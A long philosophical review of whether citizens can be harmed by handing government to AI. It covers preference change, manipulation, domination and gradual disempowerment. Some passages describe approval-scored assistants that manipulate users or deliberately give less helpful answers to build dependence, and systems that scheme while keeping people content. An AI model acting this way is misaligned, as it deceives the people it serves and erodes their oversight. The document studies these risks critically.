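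Pettigrew, as Carroll and colleagues summarise his proposal, wants people to agree both before and after a nudge that it is beneficial. ParetoUD extends this idea to long sequences of actions, but it is stricter because Pettigrew asks about people's overall judgements, which can give some weight to values they hold at other times. If the earlier Ruth gives weight v to her later values and 1 − v to her present ones, she rates keeping control at 7 − 4v and the handover at 4 + 5v, so she prefers the handover whenever v is above one third. If the earlier and later Ruth each gave equal weight to both sets of values, both would rate the handover 6.5 and keeping control 5. The change would then pass the test, which it failed when each used only her own values.

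People often give weight to the values they expect to acquire. Someone deciding whether to have a child may reasonably count the love she will feel for it. But Ruth has less reason to give weight to her future values, because the assistant selected them and earns a higher score when she adopts them. If future approval always carried weight, a system could justify almost any change by making the resulting preference strong enough.

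Rushton, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, presents another possible reason for choosing a transformative experience, which is that part of living authentically is discovering how one responds to one's own choices. An adventurous voter could support the handover for this reason. But it is a much better reason for a trial than for a permanent handover, since voters who discovered that they hated AI government would want to reverse the handover. It also does not justify an assistant in steering people towards a choice they would not otherwise have made.

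### Limits on influence and room to change one's mind

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and that ParetoUD would too often recommend doing nothing. They would let AI systems pursue people's well-being within five constraints:

- Inner coherence: the system shouldn't create lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and deeper values.
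- Reflective endorsement: she should still support what happened when she looks back on it.
- Bounded influence: her preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- Epistemic integrity: the system shouldn't increase the factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

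Reflective endorsement doesn't protect Ruth, because Kanwal and Tran judge it by her final preferences, and the later Ruth rates the handover 9. Bounded influence is more useful, but the right limit is hard to set. Their formula measures the gap at each moment between a person's expected preferences under the system's influence and her expected preferences under a baseline. The sum of these gaps must stay within a budget. Ruth's two ratings end up 4 and 5 points from where they began. If we simply add these, the gap is 9 points, which uses up 360 points of the budget over forty years when counted once a year. Any lasting change would eventually exceed a fixed budget, whether it came from propaganda or from a good school.

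Kanwal and Tran can partly avoid this by choosing a suitable baseline. For example, they suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human tutor. Doing the same for Ruth would require estimating how an ordinary election campaign would have changed her views. Kanwal and Tran also admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination.

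The last constraint applies to year 20. AI systems that couldn't tell how far voters had formed their own preferences had a reason to preserve the right of reversal, even if most citizens said they no longer cared about it.

Ruan gives a similar reason for keeping it open, contrasting induced preferences with commitments that are informed, endorsed on reflection, and revisable. An AI system may do what a person asks while gradually narrowing her capacity to ask for anything else. Requiring commitments to stay revisable is practical because nobody has to trace each preference back to its source. For her commitment to be revisable, Ruth would need to hear good arguments for human government, be able to find them convincing, and have some way to act on her new opinion. She could have all three in year 10. By year 30, she might still change her mind about the handover, but she could no longer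 vote to end it.

Whether someone can revise a preference can't be the whole test, though. If the assistant had shown Ruth a forged report on human judges, it would have deceived her, even though she might have been able to check the report and change her mind. Ruan offers a framework rather than an experiment, as do Kanwal and Tran, so it remains unclear how well anyone could apply their tests to real people.

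### Gaining influence without changing values

An adviser can also gain control over someone without changing what she wants. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks an AI assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them. A year later she still wants to go to the same places, but she follows every turn and couldn't reconstruct the route alone.

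In the model, ε is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, and it changes from one round to the next:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ)

Here η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Each round, the assistant can give the most helpful answer, for which η is zero, or a slightly less helpful one that makes the user more dependent. The less helpful answer gets less approval in that round, but the added reliance raises approval in every later round, because people are assumed to rate the same advice higher once they have stopped second-guessing the adviser.

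In Oberman's numerical example, an answer that builds dependence loses 0.1 units of approval immediately but, if the user starts with no reliance, adds 0.01 units in each later round. Reliance doesn't fade, and each round counts for 95% as much as the one before. A first answer that builds dependence therefore gains about 0.097 units over the rest of a 15-round session, which is less than it loses, but about 0.102 over the rest of a 16-round session, which is more. If the relationship has no end, the formulas imply that the assistant does best by building dependence for 64 rounds, until the user follows about 47% of its advice, and then giving only the most helpful answers. An assistant scored this way could therefore cultivate dependence in long conversations even if it is harmless in short ones.

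A pre-release safety check that tested only the effect of single messages would miss this, because the effect of each message grows as the user comes to rely on the assistant. Oberman considers two other safeguards. Capping reliance limits how much control the user can lose from then on, but may leave the assistant with an incentive to build reliance up to the cap. Resetting the relationship often enough removes that incentive. Neither safeguard undoes what the assistant has already steered the user into. A ten-year mandate for AI government would work as such a reset only if citizens also lost the habit of deferring to the AI during the break.

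Oberman calls the equation for reliance a deliberate caricature. The model omits users who use advice to form their own plans and leaves changes in what people want to future work, so it can't explain why Ruth's rating of human control fell from 7 to 3. The model's main lesson for the example country is that unchanged values would not show that citizens were still making up their own minds.

### Persuasion and manipulation

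Ruth's assistant changed her values, but schools, friends and election campaigns change people's values too. Kanwal and Tran point out that Aristotle wanted moral education to shape desire through habit, and that democratic theorists see teaching tolerance and civic participation as a task for public institutions. So the mere fact that Ruth wanted something different after their conversations can't be an objection to the assistant. It isn't easy to say what would be. Enoch, in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, remarks that everyone at least suspects that nudging offends against autonomy, but that it has proved difficult to say why.

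The assistant couldn't have avoided influencing her by trying to present the options neutrally, because any explanation of a handover has to put something first and choose some wording. Open for Debate's *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2021) reports that voters without a strong preference tend to pick the candidate at the top of the ballot. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people liked a medical treatment better when they read how many patients survived than when they read how many died, although the odds were identical.

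In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer examines the worry that nudging undermines a person's ability to reason well. This suggests that persuasion gives people reasons they can assess, while manipulation bypasses or weakens their judgement. By this test, neither the size of a change in someone's preferences nor its result shows whether the change was legitimate. If the assistant showed Ruth sentencing records, answered her questions about them and gave her the best case against the handover, that would be persuasion, even if her rating of AI government rose from 4 to 9. But if the assistant had learned that she agreed more readily when she was lonely, and saved the subject for those evenings, that would be manipulation, even if her rating rose only from 4 to 5 and AI courts really were fairer.

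One practical test, based on Colburn's idea of covert influence, is whether the assistant could tell Ruth what it was doing without spoiling the effect. If it explained why it always mentioned the courts on evenings when she was lonely, it would probably put her off. The test isn't perfect, since flattery can work on people who recognise it, and young children can't assess the reasons for what they learn. For children, a better question is whether their education leaves them able to criticise it later.

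The assistant could also mislead Ruth using only true statements, for instance by telling her about every wrongful conviction by a human judge and none by an AI court. Kanwal and Tran's rule on factual error would forbid this, because it would make her estimate of the difference between the courts less accurate. But they deliberately exclude moral disagreement from the rule. Whether self-government is worth a few more wrongful convictions is partly a moral question, and the assistant could argue one side of it every day without making Ruth's factual beliefs less accurate.

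Mill's worry about advisers who profit from their advice also applies, because an assistant scored on approval gets a higher score for each voter it wins over. This incentive doesn't prove manipulation, since honest campaigners also want to win. But campaigners have opponents who point out what they leave out, and an assistant that advises most of the electorate may have none. Its developers could reduce the danger by not scoring it on how users feel about the handover, and the country could give voters a second assistant, from a different developer, to argue the other side.

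Ines has no earlier opinion to compare with her present one, and if AI systems ran her school, they helped to form most of what she thinks about politics. Human governments also teach children to admire their constitutions, so critics can't object merely because the government taught her. They can ask whether her lessons included the arguments of the two million people who voted no, and whether she ever met anyone who still believed those arguments.

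The country could test how much of its citizens' support depends on the AI's continuing influence. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. In year 40, researchers could recruit volunteers and ask a random half to go a year without AI advice on politics, and to read and argue with other people instead. If their support for AI government fell well below that of the other half, the advice had been helping to sustain it. If their support stayed about the same as the other half's, that would be better evidence than the 95% figure, at least for people of Ruth's age. The evidence would be weaker in Ines's case, because a year without the adviser wouldn't undo her schooling.

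## Whether a content person is worse off without agency

Suppose the example country passes every check so far. Voters understood what they were choosing, no AI system manipulated them, and citizens who spend a year without AI advice still support AI government afterward. If they are worse off without control, their contentment doesn't show it.

Two citizens illustrate what a content person might lack. Ruth, who voted yes, runs her own life. She restores old boats, chooses her friends and argues with them about books. Marco lets an AI assistant choose his work, his meals and the people he dates, and he is happy with its choices. Both have lost their part in collective control, but only Marco has stopped using his personal agency.

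### If only feelings or wishes count

A hedonist would say that neither has lost anything if life feels at least as good as before. If losing her vote never causes Ruth any boredom or regret, it is hard to say when in her life the harm occurs. Hedonists can also explain why many people feel that she must be worse off. People who lose control usually suffer for it sooner or later, and we may find it hard to set that expectation aside. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, gives this reply to the case of a businessman who dies believing that his family loves him and his company is thriving, when he is wrong about both. We may think his life went badly because we can't imagine the deception lasting. Petersen adds that the same reasoning weakens the objection that hedonism would approve of a happy slave.

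Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, uses the example of happy slaves to argue that no reward can compensate people for losing their autonomy. Krook imagines AI systems that act in humanity's interests and take over its decisions, as a court-appointed conservator does for someone who can't manage their affairs. People could insist on deciding for themselves and get worse results, or submit and become something like slaves. In the 1850s, defenders of American slavery such as George Fitzhugh wrote that slaves were happy. Krook thinks modern readers can see that this didn't justify slavery, and quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, as saying that "slaves sing most when they are most unhappy".

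Douglass's remark is evidence that the slaves were not happy, so it gives no reason to think that truly content people have lost anything. Krook also says that people deprived of their freedom can't be truly happy. If that is true by definition, no fact about Ruth could count against it. More plausibly, slavery would be a terrible loss even to a slave who really was happy. But our horror at slavery also reflects whippings, sales and broken families, none of which Ruth has suffered. The comparison fits Marco better, because Krook's AI systems decide what people eat, whom they date and what work they do. Even in his case, "no reward" seems too strong. Someone who joins the army gives up a lot of autonomy for pay and training, and isn't obviously making a mistake.

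A stronger objection to hedonism is that it implies Ruth and Marco are equally well off as long as they enjoy themselves equally, even if Marco's assistant starts choosing his opinions too. A convinced hedonist will accept this, but many people who approve of Ruth's life would be uneasy about Marco's.

On a desire theory, losing something makes people worse off only if they still want it. Ruth wanted fair courts and time for her boats, and she has both. If she doesn't want a vote, she is no worse off without one. An opponent of the withdrawal who still wants self-government is worse off without it, however content he is with the rest of his life. The theory is attractive because what counts as a loss to each citizen depends on her own concerns.

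Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, recalls the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's objection to a similar view of freedom. If a prisoner is unfree only because he wants to leave, he can free himself by learning to like prison. A desire theorist can reasonably reply that the prisoner becomes better off but no freer, since welfare and freedom are different things. Celie, the main character of Alice Walker's *The Color Purple*, is a harder case. She stays for years with a husband who beats her, partly because she believes him when he says she is stupid. Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, argues that satisfying her desire to stay would not make her life go better. Desire theorists therefore usually count what people would want if rational and well informed. We have assumed that Ruth would pass that test, so on this version too she has lost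 nothing.

### Happiness that is a person's own

The philosopher Wayne Sumner accepts the hedonist's view that nothing affects a person's welfare unless it enters her experience, but he counts her happiness, meaning that she judges her life to be going well and feels fulfilled by it, as welfare only if it is authentic. As Petersen explains, authentic happiness must be informed, so that learning more would not change her judgement of her life, and autonomous, so not the product of coercion, indoctrination or exploitation. The first condition rules out the deceived businessman's happiness and the second rules out the happy slave's, but neither requires people to value particular things. Ruth meets both conditions, so on Sumner's account she has lost nothing. The same is true of Marco if he understands what his assistant does and came to rely on it freely.

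Petersen thinks the information condition gives the wrong result when someone's misery rests on a false belief. If a stranger points a toy gun at your head, counts to ten and walks away, you are terrified because you think the gun is real. Sumner's account implies that this terror does not make your life go worse while it lasts, which is hard to believe.

Hawkins's objection to the autonomy condition matters more for Ines, who grew up under AI government. Sumner favours a test devised by the philosopher John Christman, under which a value passes if the person wouldn't have resisted acquiring it had she paid attention to how she was acquiring it. Hawkins imagines a woman whose loving parents bring her up to serve men and send her to a school that teaches the same lesson. Because she trusts them, she wouldn't have resisted even if she had paid attention, so her subservience passes the test.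 If Ines trusted her teachers, her indifference to self-government could pass too, whatever they left out of her education.

But Hawkins's woman is also malnourished, exhausted and often lonely, which may mostly explain why her life seems to go badly. Ines has none of these problems. Anyone who thinks Ines or Ruth is still missing something must therefore name a good whose value doesn't depend on what she feels or wants.

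### A capability that nobody wants to use

Martha Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities includes two that concern agency. Practical reason, the ability to form a conception of a good life and plan one's own, is close to personal agency. Control over one's environment includes being able to take part effectively in the political choices that govern one's life, so it covers a person's share in collective control. Nussbaum thinks a just society must bring everyone up to a minimum level of each capability, and that more of one can't make up for too little of another.

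She asks only that people have these capabilities, not that they use them. Someone who fasts could still eat, unlike someone who is starving for lack of food. By this standard, Marco still has practical reason if he could switch off his assistant and manage without it, even though he never does. Ruth leads the more active life, but she has lost a central capability because she couldn't take part in government if she tried. Krook predicts that people will lose the skills they hand over. If so, Marco may soon lose his capability too.

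Ruth might ask what good an ability is to her if she would never use it. One answer is that a vote protects her against bad government, just as a fire escape benefits people who never have a fire. But the more reliable the government, the less this protection is worth. Nussbaum could also reply that her list describes what a just society owes its citizens and is not a complete theory of what makes a life go well. This defends the list, but it means that losing the capability may not have made Ruth's life worse.

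### Achievement when machines do everything better

Another answer is that people without agency lose the chance to achieve things. Gwen Bradford, in *Achievement* (2015), defines an achievement as a difficult process by which someone competently brings about a result. She thinks achievements are valuable because they exercise two central human capacities, reason and the will, together. A climber who reaches a summit therefore has something that a helicopter passenger with the same view lacks. By this account, Marco misses something valuable each time his assistant does something difficult for him, even if he is glad to avoid the effort.

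In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) welcomes the automation of work because he thinks work is bad for most people, but he sees the automation of the rest of life as a threat. It could block achievement, distract and manipulate people, and make the world harder to understand. It could also turn people into what he calls moral patients, who receive well-being but do not bring about change. People might merge with machines to keep up, but Danaher doubts this would be practical or much of a utopia. He prefers a future in which people spend their time inventing and playing games and exploring virtual worlds.

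In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which human effort serves no practical purpose. Hammerton (2024) explains in a review of the book that Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines do nearly all the jobs, from deep redundancy, in which people have no practical reason even to exercise or study, because tiny robots could keep them fit while they slept and AI systems could edit knowledge into their brains. For shallow redundancy, Bostrom recommends a culture that teaches people to enjoy the arts, sports, nature and conversation. In a deeply redundant world, AI systems could also set people absorbing challenges, which he calls artificial purpose, and intense pleasure and beauty might make up for any meaning still missing.

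Bostrom also questions how much meaning would be missing. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life requires orienting oneself towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good could be enough. If he is right, Ruth could have a meaningful life even if an AI system could do everything better than she does.

Games are the most convincing of these remedies because their difficulty never needed a practical purpose. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Computers have been able to beat the best human chess players for decades, and people still devote their lives to chess. *Games and the Good Life* points out that playing a game well can be an achievement. Restoring a boat can be one too, if Ruth cares about doing the work and not just having a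 boat. Friendship is even safer from automation, because even a wittier substitute can't replace a particular friend's company.

One objection to Bradford's account is that a gifted poet may write superb poems without effort, and the poems still seem to be achievements. This suggests that part of an achievement's value lies in having made something good. If so, games replace only part of what people lose. A doctor who takes up chess because AI systems now treat her patients has found another challenge, but she no longer cures anyone.

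The limits of games are clearest in politics. Former members of the country's parliament could hold mock debates, with serious preparation and close votes, and might enjoy them more than the real ones. They would exercise personal agency, but their decisions would not become law.

### Living under a kind master

Pettit's own view of freedom comes from the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome. Berlin had compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut a door whenever he liked. A slave with a kind master can do as he pleases, but only because his master lets him. Pettit calls this domination, meaning that one agent can interfere in another's choices at will, even if it never does.

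A person can be dominated without minding or even knowing it. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) describes someone who finds out afterwards that another person had such power over her. She learns that she was less free than she had thought, although nothing happened to her at the time.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this argument to benevolent AI systems far more intelligent than people. He compares people living under such systems to pets, who are still pets however kind their owners are. He argues that citizens are free under a government only if they can check its power when it fails to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. He doubts that anyone could do this to a superintelligent system. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already dominates the people who use it.

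On this account, losing collective control also affects personal agency. Ruth has as many choices in her private life as before, but the AI systems that run the courts and the armed forces could take those choices away, and since year 20 she has had no legal means of removing those systems. A defender of the handover might reply that people who live under a parliament also risk a military coup. Pettit would answer that a possible future tyrant is a danger but doesn't yet dominate anyone. In year 40, the AI systems already have the power to take away Ruth's choices.

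The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks that people object to having a master mainly because it ranks them beneath another person, and that only human beings can make someone inferior in this way. If so, government by AI would not make Ruth anyone's inferior, and might even improve on government by human ministers. Pettit agrees that a person can't rank below a corporate body, but he thinks a master's victims complain mainly about the master's power. He defines an agent as anything that reliably pursues a goal in changing circumstances, guided by its representation of them. AI systems capable of governing a country would surely qualify, so they could dominate Ruth without outranking her.

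AI government could also reduce people's power over one another. Pettit's examples of domination include an employer who may fire workers at will and a husband with legal powers that his wife lacks. If the AI courts protected Ruth from such people better than human courts had, she would be freer in relation to her fellow citizens but less free in relation to her government. Pettit thinks a state that protects people must itself be under their equally shared control. Someone who dislikes a law should then be able to regard it as bad luck rather than the act of a hostile or indifferent government. A scrupulously fair AI government might persuade Ruth of its goodwill, but she would have no share in controlling it.

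The best objection to Sparrow is in Luck's *Freedom, AI and God* (2024). A perfectly good God would dominate people by Sparrow's standard, since nobody could remove God from power, yet many people hope that such a God exists. Luck also imagines humans so corrupted by luxury that they set out to destroy or dominate every alien civilisation. An AI system that could never act against human interests would not stop them. One that could overrule them would, and that future is better even though the system dominates people. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as possible while still allowing the right kind of agent to intervene for the right reasons.

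This shows that domination may be worth accepting, but not that it does no harm. Luck accepts that people would lose some freedom, and isn't confident that a friendly AI system would be the right kind of agent. Ruth has a better reply, which is to ask how her life is any worse if the doorkeeper never shuts a door. Pettit's theory is about how free she is and what a just state would owe her. It gives her a reason to think her life is going worse only if freedom is itself part of a good life, which the hedonist denies.

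### What one vote in ten million was worth

Ruth gave up only a tiny share of collective control. A vote changes the result only if the others are evenly split. Suppose ten million people vote in a close referendum, and every result between 45% and 55% is equally likely. The number of yes votes could be anything from 4.5 million to 5.5 million, so the chance that Ruth's vote decides the result is about one in a million. If the better result were worth $1,000 to her, her vote would be worth a tenth of a cent, leaving aside any benefit to others.

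Ruth's share of control was probably worth more to her as protection than as influence. As long as ten million people share control equally, no one person can rule her. Pettit thinks free people should be able to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and equal political rights help make that possible. But Ruth could not have kept this protection by keeping her own vote if everyone else gave theirs up. So the tiny chance that one vote decides a referendum is a poor measure of what each person loses when they all lose their votes together.

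Some citizens also did much more than vote. Tomas spent twenty years campaigning to reverse the handover, and others had sat on juries or run for office. If taking part in self-government is good for the person who does it, these citizens lost much more than someone who only voted every few years.

### Putting a weight on agency

A simple calculation shows how much agency would have to matter for the withdrawal to be a net loss. Mean life satisfaction rises by 1.2 points. Suppose that an invented agency score, also out of 10, falls by 5. If agency has weight w and satisfaction has weight 1 − w, the overall change is

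1.2(1 − w) − 5w = 1.2 − 6.2w

This reaches zero when w is 1.2/6.2, or about 0.19. Withdrawal is a net gain below that weight and a net loss above it. Even someone who cares three times as much about satisfaction as about agency (w = 0.25) could therefore judge the withdrawal a loss.

The result depends heavily on what the agency score measures. The 5-point fall could, for example, be the average of a 1-point fall in personal agency and a 9-point fall in collective control.

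| What the agency score covers | Fall in the score | Withdrawal is a net loss if w is above |
|---|---|---|
| Personal agency only | 1 | 0.55 |
| The average of the two | 5 | 0.19 |
| Collective control only | 9 | 0.12 |

If people used their free time to take up crafts and games, their personal agency might rise. Withdrawal would then be a gain for anyone who counted only personal agency, whatever weight they gave it. The 9-point fall is also disputable because it measures the influence citizens had as a group. A score for each citizen's separate influence, one part in ten million, would hardly fall.

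Some people could lose both satisfaction and agency even if average satisfaction rose. If each supporter's satisfaction rose by 2 points and each opponent's fell by 2, the mean would still rise by 1.2 (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2). Opponents whose agency also fell would be worse off whatever the weight. The calculation may also count some of the loss twice, since people's satisfaction already reflects how they feel about their agency. And the 0.19 threshold applies only to these scales. If researchers scored agency out of 100, the same loss would be a fall of 50 and the threshold would be about 0.02.

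A deeper objection is that satisfaction and agency shouldn't be measured on one scale. Pettit lists five ways in which domination over a single choice can vary, including how long the power lasts, what kind of interference it allows and how little the dominator would lose by interfering. Because this makes freedom hard to add up, he asks instead whether people have enough protected choices to count as equally free. Nussbaum also sets minimum levels instead of assigning weights. If the minimum agency score were 4 and the country's score had fallen from 8 to 3, no rise in satisfaction could make up for the shortfall.

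A minimum is easier to defend than Krook's claim that no reward can compensate for lost autonomy, which would forbid trading even a trivial choice for relief from severe pain. But defenders of a minimum still have to explain why it should be 4 and not 2. Optimists about withdrawal face a similar problem. Hammerton objects that Bostrom suggests rich experiences might make up for a lack of meaning but doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other.

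Some improvements would be worth making even without agreement on how much weight to give agency. Suppose a usable right to reverse the withdrawal reduced the fall in collective control from 9 points to 4. The average fall in agency would then be 2.5, and withdrawal would be a net loss only if w were above about 0.32. Maintaining the necessary skills and institutions might make life slightly less pleasant. But even someone who gave agency a weight of only 0.1, and so approved of the original withdrawal, should accept a drop of up to about 0.28 points in satisfaction in exchange for the right to reverse it.

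## Whether people should hand over control for better decisions

Weighing citizens' satisfaction against their agency leaves out everyone else their government affects. It also assumes the rise in satisfaction will last. Some supporters of a handover think AI systems would decide so much better that people should give up control even if they would rather keep it. The main reply is that people who give up control will eventually lose their comfort too.

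### The case for handing over

Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, thinks AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He points out that people who elect representatives also hand power to others, and he gives three reasons why AI systems could use it better:

- Virtue: evolution shaped people without regard to morality, while developers can build AI systems to be compassionate and honest, with no obvious upper limit.
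- Competence: governments will face problems that may be too hard for people, such as sharing out the resources of space without wasting them in a race.
- Speed: during very fast technological change, some threats may need a response before any human could work one out.

He would already prefer the decisions of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough to hold the office. He argues that AI models give more reasonable answers to high-stakes questions than most people do, but this is weak evidence of how they would behave after years in power.

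These reasons could also support AI systems that only carried out people's present values. Adelstein wants systems that reflect on moral questions and change their minds, because he thinks most of the future's possible value depends on questions that philosophers haven't settled. One is whether adding a happy person always makes the world better. Totalists say it does, while critical-level theorists say it does only if the person's life is good enough to pass some threshold. If the best way to increase total welfare is to create huge numbers of barely happy beings, a critical-level theorist could think the totalist's ideal world worse than an empty one. The critical-level theorist's own ideal world might achieve only about 1% of the value the totalist thinks possible.

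He compares three futures. In an optimal world, AI systems discover the right values and act on them. If there are no moral facts to discover, they can still produce a compromise world by acting like a parliament that gives each moral view seats in proportion to its support among people who have reflected carefully. In an unguided world, which he expects if humans keep control, nobody aims at any moral ideal. He guesses that the compromise world is worth less than a tenth of the optimal world, and the unguided world less than a tenth of the compromise world.

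Suppose the optimal world is worth 100, the unguided one is worth 1, and a failed handover is worth nothing. Handing over then has the higher expected value whenever it has more than a 1% chance of producing the optimal world. But this assumes that humans could never reach the optimal world themselves. If humans with AI advisers had a 20% chance, keeping control would be worth 20.8 (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 1), and a handover would need more than a 20.8% chance to beat it. The choice therefore depends on who is more likely to find the right values and act on them, since the size of the stakes doesn't favour either side.

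Adelstein doubts that humans would act on moral truths even if an AI system told them what they were. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, and he expects most people to ignore AI advice about the suffering of wild animals. He compares a human veto over a wiser AI system to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The comparison assumes that the AI system is wiser, which needs to be proved. Chess results show that Carlsen is better, but there is no agreed measure of moral judgement. A veto also protects people from an AI system that is clever and hostile, a danger that the chess comparison leaves out.

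Adelstein accepts much of this, and sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions.

| Condition | What Adelstein asks for | The example country |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming, such as good behaviour when they have the chance to misbehave | Unknown, since scheming systems might also keep citizens content |
| Philosophical aptitude | Systems that want to find moral truths and sometimes hold views that people don't | Unknown |
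| No lock-in | Systems that keep revising their values in response to evidence | Unknown, though the citizens' own right to reverse the handover lapsed |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons | Forty years of steady government would be some evidence |
| Intelligence | Ability that matches the decisions, and immense superiority before the systems take most of them | Plausible by year 40, unknown in year 0 |
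| Testing | Success in lower-stakes work, such as running a company, then a period of advising on major decisions | The example mentions no trial before the vote |

Philosophical aptitude is the hardest condition to check. Adelstein suggests surveying professional philosophers and building benchmarks, but an episode of Forethought's podcast raises the question of whether people could even recognise philosophy better than their own. Its host, Fin Moorhouse, doubts that having AI systems evaluate themselves would work well enough. The first two conditions are also in tension. A system that had discovered an unfamiliar moral truth and a system with bad values would both disagree with people, so disagreement alone couldn't distinguish them. Adelstein would partly guard against this by requiring leading models from different developers to agree on a plan. That would help against one company's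 bias, but less against errors that all the models had learned from similar data.

### Who loses a say

Adelstein answers the objection that a handover disenfranchises people by arguing that human rule might disenfranchise far more beings. He expects nearly all future beings capable of feeling to be digital minds, which may have no power if humans keep it all. He suggests giving AI systems political rights, after which they would come to make most decisions because they would outnumber people. The argument works only if digital minds are conscious, or likely enough to be conscious that their numbers make up for the doubt. His proposal would also let anyone who can copy a digital mind create more voters.

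He also questions whether taking part in government has any value apart from its results. Nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer must have a vote on which treatments scientists develop. But those people can vote out the government that funds the scientists, and a handover could remove that power too.

His most conciliatory proposal is to divide the universe. Humans could keep full control of the solar system while AI systems decided what to do with everything beyond it, where nearly all the resources are. People who care mainly about life on Earth would give up little that they want.

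### The decline of the aristocracy

Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, distinguishes violent disempowerment from peaceful disempowerment, in which humans lose most of their relative wealth and authority but keep their rights. He compares the peaceful kind to the decline of the landowning aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. The landowners lost their dominance as a class, but many prospered by investing in industry, because most of the new wealth didn't come at their expense. He also thinks that AI systems with sophisticated minds may deserve freedom for their own sake. Nobody would accept a plan to engineer children who existed only to serve their parents, and he sees no good reason to treat such AI systems differently because they aren't biological.

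Lukas Finnveden replied to Barnett that commoners caught up with aristocrats by earning wages. Because developers can copy AI systems cheaply, competition would probably push the systems' wages down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. Barnett thinks their wages could stay higher for a while, and sees nothing wrong with AI systems earning only enough to keep running. If Finnveden is right, AI systems may never overtake humans the way industrialists overtook landowners, at least not by working for pay.

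David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit and colleagues, treats the same history as a warning. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that the English aristocracy owned the land and had political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. As he understands it, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. Barnett and Duvenaud could both be right, since some families can thrive while their class declines. But neither account shows what would have happened to aristocrats if nobody had needed anything from them and they had been unable to earn a living.

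### Whether handing over to aligned AI is bad at all

Tom Davidson, who has studied how people could use AI to seize power, asks in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* why anyone should assume that handing over decisions is bad. He describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and compares keeping them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He thinks aligned AI systems could do better on all three counts and even increase people's effective control of their situation, so refusing to hand over decisions to them could be a grave mistake.

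"Effective control" here means getting the results one wants, whoever makes the decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses a similar idea, and offers a framework for how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A passenger has this kind of control over where a taxi goes, but only while the driver has a reason to take her there. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that AI systems would continue to have such a reason to serve people.

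### Why the comfort might not last

Kulveit and colleagues begin by noting that economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to function. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60% of national income and consumer spending about 70%. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Even a dictator has to keep most people alive and reasonably cooperative.

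If AI systems do all the work that firms and governments now need people for, and do it better, firms and governments lose one reason to treat people well. This can happen without anyone planning it, because each employer who replaces a worker is just trying to keep up with competitors.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative economic disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of resources, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first can turn into the second. Suppose people start with all the income, and their income grows by 2% a year while the economy grows by 10%. After forty years they earn 2.2 times as much, but their share of total income has fallen to about 5%. Most goods may be so cheap that nobody minds the smaller share, but if land prices have risen as fast as the economy, a family can afford only about a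 twentieth as much land as before.

Culture changes too. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, which limited how harmful a lasting belief could be. Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect that he describes as rejecting both violence and sex. AI systems could keep spreading such ideas however badly the human believers fared. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment begins with culture, because people govern the economy and the state by the values they get from it. It cites social media algorithms as proof that this is already happening, though researchers disagree about how much those algorithms change people's politics.

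States have often given people rights and schooling because they needed something in return. Duvenaud repeats an account by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, in which Prussia began educating ordinary people in the 1700s because armies with muskets needed large numbers of trained men. A government that gets its money from AI companies and its security from machines doesn't need its people in this way. The nearest existing cases are rentier states, which get their income from oil or other resources instead of their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so, says that most people in countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, and the error matters here because many Saudis live comfortably with almost no political power. Norway also has oil,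 and its people have both comfort and political power, which Duvenaud attributes to the strong democracy it already had. The comparison suggests that people who want to share in new wealth should secure control of the government before the wealth arrives.

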